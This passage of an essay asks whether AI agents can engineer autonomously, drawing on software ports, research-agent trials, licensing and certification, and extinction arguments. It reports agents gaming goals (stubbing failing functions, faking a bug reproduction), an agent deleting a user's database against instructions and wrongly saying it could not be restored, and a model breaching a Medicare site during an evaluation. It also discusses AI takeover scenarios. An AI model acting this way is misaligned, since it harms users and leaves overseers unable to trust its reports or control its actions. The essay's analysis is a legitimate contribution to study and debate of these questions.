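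A language model starts each new session much as Naur's second group did, with the program text and any notes left behind. Naur's belief that nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone now looks too strict, since Claude found confirmed bugs in Ghostty while directed by someone who did not know the program. But finding a bug takes less understanding than extending a program without spoiling its design.

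### A port with a million checks

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner had Claude agents translate all of Bun, a program he created, from the programming language Zig to another called Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Zig left programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

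Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. To translate it, Sumner used about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong without seeing the first agent's reasoning. When the agents first tried to compile the translated code, they got about 16,000 errors, which they divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's existing tests. On one version of Linux, there are 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms, and he says nobody skipped or deleted any.

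Sumner estimates that the job cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own model. But the result is in use, since Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in a released copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

The agents did not have to decide what Bun should do, because its users and developers had settled that over several years and the tests recorded many of their decisions. Sumner made the remaining large choices himself. He decided that a rewrite was worth trying, that the agents should do it all at once, and that the new code should follow the old almost line by line. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all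 1,448.

He also noticed when the agents met a goal without doing the work. When told to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Compiling is a checkable goal, but somebody had to notice that meeting it was no longer a sign of progress.

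Naur's account helps explain why Sumner wanted such a literal translation. Sumner's team understood the old code, so they could follow the new version. An elegant redesign might have been better Rust, but the team would have had to learn it from the code alone.

The port introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, an agent set a storage size to 64 as a temporary stand-in for a value that had been 2,048 or more, and noted this in a comment. Nobody replaced it, and some real projects hit the limit. Other faults came from lines that look alike in both languages but behave differently. Nineteen is few for a program of this size, about one for every 28,000 lines, though users may find more.

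### When the tests are part of the job

Bun's agents already had tests to work with. Agents do less well when they write their own, according to *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, a 2026 essay by the programmer Dan Luu. He once asked an agent which change had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible change and produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the failure by hand, he found that the agent had built an artificial environment to fake it.

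Luu finds that the tests models write by default are poor and miss combinations of inputs that a person in a hurry would try. He doesn't conclude that people must read all the code. He spent a decade at Centaur, a small chip designer that did not review code by default and shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Centaur had about as many test engineers as designers, and around 1,000 machines that constantly generated and ran new tests. Much of the judgment about quality there went into deciding what to test.

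Passing tests may also not be enough for the people who maintain the code. In August 2025, METR reported giving 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38 percent of the tasks, but METR's reviewers thought none of it was ready to merge as it stood. Common problems included missing documentation and inadequate tests. Models have improved a lot since then. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal. That is the opinion of people at the company that makes the model, and outside maintainers may have other standards.

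### Research questions without a test

A research question may have no equivalent of Bun's tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers by other researchers, submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents could not look up the answers, and the papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would.

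Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. It could search the web, delegate work to other agents, and request reviews from several AI tools. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to handle logistics, extend the deadline, and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

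The original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them within ten hours when the results were disappointing. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other failed to build a detector and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

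The agents could frame a question sensibly at the start, but they couldn't reframe it well when their experiments went badly, which is what Schön thought was difficult. Trying to prove that a detector is impossible was also a kind of reframing, but a convenient one, because it let the agent count its own failures as evidence.

The agents' own AI reviewer did not accept a draft in any of about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared the work finished seven hours before its deadline, shortly after another rejection. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems, but it used up its budget in just over two days.

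Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, and nobody gave human researchers the same question and six days, so the experiment doesn't show how far the agents were behind people. Some of the researchers who ran it acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues published most of the material so that others could judge it, and the low scores leave little doubt that these two papers were weak.

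Agents do much better when a research question comes with a score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

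### How often people step in

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. But over the previous six months, even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

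An intervention may be anything from a one-word answer to the rescue of a failing task, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of these tasks would have failed without one. The rate still matters for longer work, because an agent that completes half of such tasks unaided would complete ten independent ones in a row only about once in a thousand tries. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI system to judge success and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes.

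OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions and would need less human input.

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A person may still have chosen the work that Claude led, so the figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

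In June Anthropic had named three things people still did better: choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognizing a dead end. Kirgis and colleagues' agents struggled with the last two in particular. Similarly, Michelle Brush, an engineering director at Google, argued in a November 2025 talk that automating part of a job leaves people with the harder part. In software, according to InfoQ's *QConSF 2025* report of her talk, that means more difficult troubleshooting and more reliance on judgment.

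### Whether judgment can be trained

People develop engineering judgment by making decisions, seeing what happens and hearing what more experienced colleagues think. Anthropic suggests that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire.

Its best evidence comes from 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Anthropic showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 was judged better than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 was judged better 64 percent of the time.

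Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong, so the 64 percent figure doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative. Some of that gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain because, with 129 moments, chance could easily move either figure by 8 or 9 points.

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Bun's tests could supply large numbers of these scores, many of which would point to a particular mistake. By contrast, an expert may need days to grade one research paper, and a rejection doesn't show which of the paper's hundreds of decisions was the bad one.

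AI reviewers would be much cheaper. Kirgis and colleagues think theirs might be good enough to train with, because it recognized that the two drafts were weak. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both. Researchers could test the reviewer on a mixture of strong and weak papers to see whether it ranks them as experts do. Even if it does, a model in training might learn to get high scores from the reviewer instead of doing better research. The agents already gave too much weight to the most lenient of their reviewing tools and cited its approval in their final reports.

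Feedback on single decisions would be more useful. When an engineer interrupts an agent, the record shows what the agent was about to do and what the engineer preferred, and AI companies have many such records. A model trained on them could learn to anticipate its users' corrections, but it would also learn the users' mistakes. To do better than its users, it would need to learn how the decisions turned out. The histories of old software projects already contain some of this information. They show which designs lasted and which ones people had to replace, so a developer could train a model now on consequences that took ten years to appear.

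Old records can't show what people will want once their work changes. In 1921 few pilots had flown for hours on instruments while working a radio, so a model trained on pilots' opinions from that time might well have advised designers not to bother with stability. A system that decides what to build needs continuing feedback from users. Luu has built a modest version of this, in which an agent responds to customer complaints by proposing a fix and adding a test for the fault. He still hasn't managed to build a loop that keeps improving software without outside feedback from people or from the program in use.

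## Responsibility, certification and trust

The legal objection to autonomous engineering would apply even to an agent that had good judgment and every ability that Cantrill says programs lack. An American county that used such an agent to design a bridge would still need a licensed engineer to sign the plans, because state law requires one and a program can't hold a license.

Being able to do engineering work is different from having standing, which means that other people can hold someone to account for the work by suing them, taking away their license, or no longer trusting them. Even people can have one without the other. A gifted graduate may be able to design a bridge but lack a license, and a licensed engineer who has grown careless still has standing.

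Most American engineers never need a license, because states generally exempt people who design products for a manufacturer. A server like Oxide's doesn't need a licensed engineer's signature, so standing at Oxide depends mostly on what customers and colleagues will accept.

### What an engineer's seal means

An engineer's seal is a stamp with the engineer's name and license number. By sealing a set of plans, the engineer confirms that they were in "responsible charge" of the work. Ethics training from North Carolina's transportation department (NCDOT, 2026) lists what the state expects of the signer, and most of the list concerns ability.

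| What the signer must do | Could a program do it? |
|---|---|
| Know the scope of the work, its needs and its limits | Yes, if it is good enough at the job |
| Answer questions about engineering decisions | Partly, though its explanation may not be the real reason |
| Keep the calculations, drawings and other records | Easily |
| Have authority to change or reject the work | Only if somebody grants it |
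| Accept full responsibility | Not under present law |

The signer also has the burden of proving all this. Several professionals can certify one piece of work, as long as each notes under the seal which part they are responsible for.

The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers has applied the idea to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which considers an environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired. The engineer uses AI to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to the equipment at the site. The engineer checks the report thoroughly against journal articles but gives the design only a cursory look. The client then finds that the design has misaligned dimensions and lacks safety features that local regulations require.

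The board ruled that the engineer acted unethically by sealing a design without having been in responsible charge of it. It had no objection to the drafting tool itself. The board approved of how the engineer had checked the report, but objected that the engineer had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out technical citations.

NSPE defines responsible charge as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". Reviewing drawings afterwards without having taken part in the design doesn't count. Read literally, this rules out autonomous engineering no matter how good the result is. A licensed engineer couldn't properly seal a perfect bridge designed by a program, even after checking every number.

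The board seems less strict in practice. It accepted that the report was under the engineer's direction and control, although the AI had written the first draft and the engineer had mostly checked it afterwards. It compared using AI to supervising an intern, and said the engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations, and understand the result before accepting it. The ruling is also inconsistent on whether the engineer must tell the client. In the discussion, the board says that the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the society's rule on giving credit, but in the conclusion it says the engineer has no obligation to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it.

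The board had considered new tools before. In 1990 it allowed engineers to seal drawings made with computer-aided design software. In 1998 it considered an engineer who had bought a CD-ROM advertised as letting anyone design a highway by pointing and clicking. The board ruled that the engineer could not ethically use it to sell design services in a field they knew nothing about. According to PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in the Age of AI*, the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a similar policy in July 2024, deciding that AI can assist professional judgment but can't replace it.

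NSPE's rulings concern what the signer must know and do. Its board did not measure what the software could do, so the board's statement that AI cannot replicate an experienced engineer's review is an opinion. NSPE is a society of licensed engineers, who have an interest in keeping the license necessary.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

Almost every stage of aircraft certification involves both evidence and signatures. The table shows a simplified version of the process for a new airliner in the United States, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the regulator.

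| Step | Evidence | Accountable signature |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the test parts match the design | Inspections against the drawings | The manufacturer signs a statement of conformity |
| Test the structure | The wing holds 1.5 times the highest expected load for three seconds | An engineer authorized by the FAA signs that the data meet the rule |
| Fly the airplane | Instrument records and pilots' findings | FAA staff sign an inspection report |
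| Approve the design | All the results together | The manufacturer certifies compliance, and the FAA issues a type certificate |
| Release each airplane built | Inspection of that airplane | The FAA or its delegate signs an airworthiness certificate |

Programs can already do some of the work in the middle column, such as calculating loads. They could also fill in the forms in the right-hand column, but nobody could take a program to court if something went wrong.

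Signatures are needed partly because testing cannot fully show that a design is safe. The FAA wants any failure that would destroy the airplane to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A hundred test airplanes flying ten hours a day would take about 2,700 years to fly a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore combine tests of individual parts with assumptions about how the parts fail.

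Suppose two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and losing both would be fatal. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is one in ten billion, well within the limit of one in a billion. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice, the chance rises to about one in 100 million, ten times the limit. An engineer who signs the analysis is responsible for the assumption of independence as well as the arithmetic.

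Boeing's 737 MAX had the required approvals, even though its flight-control software could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize the problem and counter it. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A US House committee later blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Accountability did not prevent the crashes, but regulators afterwards grounded the airplane worldwide, and in 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

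AI companies often announce what their agents have built without giving outsiders anything to inspect. In May 2026 Google said that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google did not release it, the code or the agents' logs. Google also did not report checking whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems online. The system may be good, but a certifier could not assess it without the unreleased material.

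### When a signature is an empty check

A signature can be evidence that the work is good, and it can name someone who will answer for the work if it isn't. It is evidence only if the signer is less likely to sign bad work than good work.

Suppose that 95 percent of designs are good, so the odds that a design is good are 19 to 1. A careful reviewer signs 98 percent of the good designs and 20 percent of the bad ones. The signature then multiplies the odds by 98 ÷ 20, which makes them about 93 to 1, and only about 1 percent of the signed designs are bad. If a reviewer signs everything, 5 percent of the signed designs are bad, the same share as before the review. An injured person can still learn from that reviewer's signature whom to sue, but can't learn anything from it about the quality of the design.

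The faster AI tools produce work, the less time reviewers have to check each piece. An engineer with 40 hours a week can spend four hours on each of ten designs. If AI tools deliver a hundred, each one gets 24 minutes, but the engineer is still liable for all of them. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of someone who takes the blame for a machine they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

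Oxide's guidelines on LLMs are meant to prevent this by making the author do more of the checking. They rank five values: responsibility, rigor, empathy, teamwork and urgency. Responsibility comes first because the employee answers for whatever the tool produces. Urgency comes last because Oxide thinks many organizations have put speed above everything else. Engineers must review generated code themselves before asking a colleague to. They shouldn't respond to the colleague's comments by regenerating all the code, because the colleague would have to start the review over.

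The guidelines explain the problem most clearly in a passage about prose. Readers normally assume that the writer has put in more work than they will have to, so a difficult sentence is worth some effort. But a writer who uses an LLM may have spent less time producing a text than the reader spends on it, and may not understand it. Code reviewers can be in the same position as these readers.

Oxide bans its staff from using LLMs to write personal messages or anything public, because readers of those care who is speaking. Staff may use an LLM for documentation and similar working texts if they verify the result, because those readers mainly want the content to be correct. Most engineering is closer to documentation, since customers mainly want the product to work.

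Oxide is also wary of the disclosure that NSPE favors, because it thinks volunteering that an LLM did the work can be a way of distancing oneself from it. Both worries are reasonable, since a client may want to know where to look for mistakes and a colleague wants to know that the author stands behind the work.

### Cantrill on trust

The guidelines say that an LLM "cannot be held accountable", and Cantrill explains why in his talk *Trust as Infrastructure* (2025). People who choose an operating system or a database need it to keep working for years, so they have to project its competence into the future. Cantrill calls that projection trust, and thinks it always ultimately depends on people. For instance, Oxide's servers prove that they are genuine using secret keys held in secure hardware. Those keys depend on a secret that Oxide keeps in a safe deposit box under armed guard, and customers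 have to trust that Oxide created that secret properly.

For Cantrill, accountability means being able to say who made a decision and to understand why, even if we disagree with it. Society then decides on the consequences, from not buying a product to prison. He says computers have no accountability, and cites a line, attributed to a 1979 IBM document, that a computer must therefore never make a management decision.

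In his example, an AI agent from the software company Replit destroyed a user's database in 2025. The user had told it in capital letters not to change anything without permission. When the user asked about the incident, the agent wrote that it had violated his instruction and rated the damage at 95 out of 100. Replit's chief executive took responsibility.

The agent partly met Cantrill's own definition, since anyone could see what it had done and it explained why. But a language model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything, so the one it gave may not have been true. It had also told the user, incorrectly, that the data could not be restored. The agent itself faced no consequences. An employee who had wiped a customer's database would probably be more careful afterwards. A new session of the same agent would be just as likely to do it again unless Replit changed something,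 so consequences have an effect only if they reach the company.

Cantrill also warns that too much checking destroys trust. The conference's organizer asked everyone to take a Covid test and accepted a photo as proof. Photos are easy to fake, but Cantrill thinks supervising the tests would have been worse. He says colleagues do their best work when they trust one another. Oxide encourages trust by hiring people who share its values, recording every meeting, and making everyone's pay public.

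Managers trust people partly because constant supervision is expensive and insulting. Much of this doesn't carry over to agents. An agent's logs can record every action it takes, and managers can read them without worrying about morale, though there may be far too much to read.

### OpenAI before an Australian inquiry

On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics on a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, in The Straits Times, reports that the model was searching for answers during an OpenAI evaluation and that no personal health records were involved. The company learned of the breach in August and told the government by emailing a publicly listed address on September 10, 84 days after the breach.

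Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agrees that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It is spending over $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data for more incidents. If all of that were text, a person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need about 60 million years. People can take responsibility for records on that scale only by relying on other programs to search them.

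The committee questioned an executive, not the agent, much as Replit's chief executive had answered for the lost database. Companies have long answered for machines and employees, so an AI's lack of standing need not prevent it from doing engineering work if a company is willing to take responsibility for the result. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* already recommends that organizations appoint a named executive to answer for the risks of their AI use.

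OpenAI changed its practices in response to being held accountable, though late. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. OpenAI also told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

Australia is also changing its law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One is to consider a new criminal offense for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by their models. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that AI companies will have to report breaches, which was previously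 voluntary. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

It is less clear whether OpenAI broke any existing law. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

DT Next's *Product liability*, a newspaper editorial, argues that people harmed by AI can already sue its makers, so courts may not need new laws. Usually they have to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, which is difficult when an agent does something its developers didn't expect. Under strict liability, which applies to especially dangerous activities, the company is liable even if it had no warning. The editorial compares this to owning a tiger that bites a neighbor, and notes that lawmakers once applied strict liability to aviation.

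### Slow adoption where safety matters

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, partly because of rules and habits like these. Their original essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* summarizes their view that new methods, useful applications and widespread adoption arrive on different timescales. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, and many systems in those fields still use decades-old statistical tools.

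One of their examples is a program from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan reported in 2021 that it missed about two-thirds of the cases at their hospital. Its poor performance is a good reason for caution, but the problem was the program's ability. The case is also a poor example of slow adoption, because hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the program.

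In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied to Thompson (2026) in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They restated their argument that before a new capability affects the economy, companies have to build products around it, change how their staff work, and deal with regulation. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks its dangers are abnormal because new abilities can surprise even its developers. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but says Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay understates how much AI could change human life.

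Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers can cause harm even if organizations adopt nothing. The Medicare breach suggests that accidents can too. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and no Australian agency had chosen to use it. Even if a hospital's approval process keeps unreliable programs away from its patients, an agent in another company's test could still breach the hospital's website.

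They also argue against "extraordinary" government action, which they judge by three features: it restricts activity before anybody has shown harm, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. Aircraft certification has the first feature, since a manufacturer must show that an airliner is safe before selling it. But it came from ordinary legislation, and its burden falls on the company that builds the airplane. Certification for AI agents that act on their own could work the same way. Restricting a general model because a customer might misuse it is harder to defend by these criteria.

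### A limit or a choice?

Society already gives legal standing to some things that aren't people. A corporation has no body or feelings, but it can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. A legislature could let a program seal engineering plans if its owner put up enough money to cover any harm it caused. A program's lack of standing is therefore mostly a choice, and often a sensible one, because a person in charge has a reason to be careful and injured people need someone who can pay.

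An aircraft type certificate, which covers a design and holds its manufacturer responsible, may be a better model for certifying AI than an engineer's personal license. When a board suspends an engineer, other engineers can keep working. But copies of one AI model probably share the same faults, so a serious mistake by one would cast doubt on all of them. Regulators faced a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX and grounded every plane of that type.

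Ability still matters in deciding who should be in charge. A certifier needs to know how often a system fails and in what conditions, and an engineer in responsible charge has to explain decisions truthfully. If programs can't yet do that reliably, lawmakers have good reason to keep a person in charge.

Whether AI engineering can be autonomous depends on what kinds of human involvement count as help. Human teams also need inspectors and customers to accept their work, so acceptance by an outsider shouldn't count. A licensed engineer who directs the design from conception to completion does count, and where the law requires one, an AI cannot be fully autonomous, however capable it is. That requirement would become harder to defend if programs built up a better safety record than licensed engineers in some field. Legislators would then have to weigh the value of having a person to blame against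 the failures that programs could prevent.

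## What the claim implies for AI progress and AI risk

Licensing rules slow down companies that obey them, but they would not stop a program that was trying to kill people. Cantrill's conclusion about extinction therefore has to depend on what programs can do. In the talk, he moves quickly from arguing that AI cannot engineer autonomously to treating the existential risk as refuted, and then turns to other dangers.

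### From engineering to extinction

Cantrill's conclusion follows only if killing everyone would take a newly engineered weapon, an AI would have to engineer it without human help, and programs will never be able to do so. A critic can doubt any of these assumptions without disputing anything he says about Oxide.

A catastrophe might not need a new weapon, because dangerous germs already exist. José Luis Ricón's Nintil essay *Set Sail For Fail?* mentions a researcher who recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that doesn't infect people, for about $100,000. But no known disease has come close to killing everyone, and Cantrill is right to stress that extinction means everyone dies, including people on remote islands.

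Extinction might not involve a weapon. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect if an AI doesn't care about them and uses the world's resources for its own ends. This contradicts Cantrill's premise about weapons but makes engineering more important, because covering the land with factories would take far more engineering than making a single weapon. An AI that killed everyone would also need a way to keep itself running, because people make its chips and repair its power lines.

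Even if Cantrill is right and no program ever engineers anything on its own, AI would still be useful to engineers, as he says himself, and some engineers work for people who want weapons. Those engineers would supply the resilience and teamwork. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s but failed to make an effective biological weapon. A better AI tool might have helped such a group more than AI helped the novices in the biology trial. A permanent limit on autonomy would therefore stop a program from engineering a disaster alone, but people could still cause one with its help.

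People can also help with a project without knowing its purpose. During the Second World War, thousands of workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, operated machines that separated uranium without knowing it was for an atomic bomb, but the physicists who solved the bomb's unexpected problems knew what they were working on. An AI could probably buy routine work from people who didn't know what it was for, but it would have to find the causes of failures itself or deceive experts about what they were working on.

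If the limit only slows programs down, the delay gives people time to notice what they are doing. Each failed prototype requires another order, and whoever handles it might wonder what it is for. Suppose each contact with an outsider has a 2 percent chance of alerting someone. A project with 50 contacts would stay secret about 36 percent of the time, and one with 200 contacts less than 2 percent of the time. So trial and error offers some protection even against a program that would eventually succeed, as long as the people who notice can intervene.

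Cantrill objects that nobody has a method behind the 5 percent chance of annihilation. But calling the risk "de minimis" is also a claim about probability, and a much more confident one. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 5 percent if programs learn to engineer autonomously and zero if they never do. Someone who is 90 percent sure that they never will should put the risk at 0.5 percent, or one in 200. Putting it at one in a million would require being 99.998 percent sure, and five faults at one company can't justify that much confidence.

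### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

Cantrill recommends that anyone worried about molecular nanotechnology read the debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. He says he once read an entire book on the technology before realizing that nobody had built any of it.

Drexler, an engineer, popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed assemblers, tiny machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. Smalley was a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules shaped like soccer balls.

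In a 2001 article in Scientific American, Smalley pointed out that one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place 6 × 10²³ atoms, the number in 12 grams of carbon. The proposal therefore depends on assemblers that copy themselves. At the same speed, a machine made of a billion atoms could copy itself in one second. Given enough energy and raw material, 50 doublings would produce about 10¹⁵ machines in under a minute, and together they would contain more than 12 grams of carbon.

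Smalley thought a molecular assembler was impossible for two reasons. When a bond forms, many neighboring atoms take part in the reaction, so an assembler would need many "fingers" to control them all. But the fingers would be made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for enough fingers. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers.

Drexler replied in 2003, first in open letters and then in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News, that he had never proposed such fingers. He wanted to position whole molecules and let them react by ordinary chemistry. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins in cells, do precise work without gripping every atom.

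Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so machines like them could not make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water, because pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended. Drexler said that ribosomes were only a proof of principle, and that his factories would bring molecules together mechanically instead of letting them meet by chance in a liquid. Cantrill makes Smalley's point with a joke about wet and dry chemistry, in which the believer chooses dry and has to invent a new branch of chemistry.

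Experiments since then have given each side some support. In 2003 a Japanese group used the tip of an atomic force microscope to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place, using only mechanical contact. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine that moves along a track and joins amino acids in a set order. Three chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for designing molecular machines.

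So mechanical positioning can produce a chosen reaction, at least in special conditions, which contradicts the broadest version of Smalley's objection. But the silicon experiment needed a cold vacuum and a large instrument to move one atom, and Leigh's machine took hours to add a few amino acids. Nobody appears to have built a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that copies itself. The problem is therefore probably very hard, though few laboratories have worked on it directly.

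### Can an AI design such machines by thought alone?

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave his simplest account of how an AI could kill everyone. In the passage that Ricón quotes, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that send back proteins, and gets an unsuspecting person to mix them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds "diamondoid bacteria" that live on sunlight and air, spread around the world and attack everyone at once. Kelly mocked nearly the same story in 2008, but without this ending. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a critical history of the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria".

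This plan requires the proteins to work almost the first time, although nobody has made anything similar. The AI would have to predict their behavior by calculation. The computing needed for an exact calculation generally grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. With a common one, the computing grows roughly with the cube of the structure's size, so a structure 100 times larger takes about a million times as much. Some methods need far less computing, but most assume that no bonds break or form, and an assembler works by forming bonds. Chemists also check approximations against measurements of similar structures, and no such measurements exist for an assembler.

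An AI has one advantage over someone who studies nature, because it can choose what to build. Engineers often avoid designs whose behavior they can't predict and leave wide margins in the rest, and an AI could do the same. It could also have many designs built at once. If each of 500 designs had an independent 1 percent chance of working, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one worked. But the designs would share the AI's mistaken assumptions, so their failures wouldn't be independent. Someone would also have to find out which design had worked before the AI could start on the next stage.

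In a forum exchange, *What if he just said “Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing?”*, one participant estimates that building the laboratories for nanotechnology research could easily take more than a year. He argues that an AI would have to develop the technology before taking over the world for it to help with the takeover. The other agrees that the problem is extremely hard but thinks an AI could gain power by some other means and research nanotechnology afterwards.

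Some technologies did begin as calculations that turned out to be right. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out in 1903 that liquid fuels could take a rocket into space. His equation can be written as

starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(speed needed ÷ exhaust speed)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometers per second, including losses. A rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust moves at about 4.4 kilometers per second, must start out 8.5 times as heavy as it ends up. With a fuel whose exhaust moves at 2 kilometers per second, it must start out 110 times as heavy, which leaves almost nothing for the structure and cargo. Tsiolkovsky could show on paper that spaceflight was possible and which fuels to use. But no rocket reached space until 41 years later, and engineers spent much of that time finding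 out why engines failed.

Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to support its claim. Its main complaint is that almost nobody has estimated how hard it would be for a very capable AI to develop nanotechnology or new bioweapons. It proposes that researchers precisely define one technology, state their assumptions about how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what machines they can use, and estimate how long the project would take. It knows of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's calculation that a solar power system built with plentiful robot labor could double in size in a matter of weeks.

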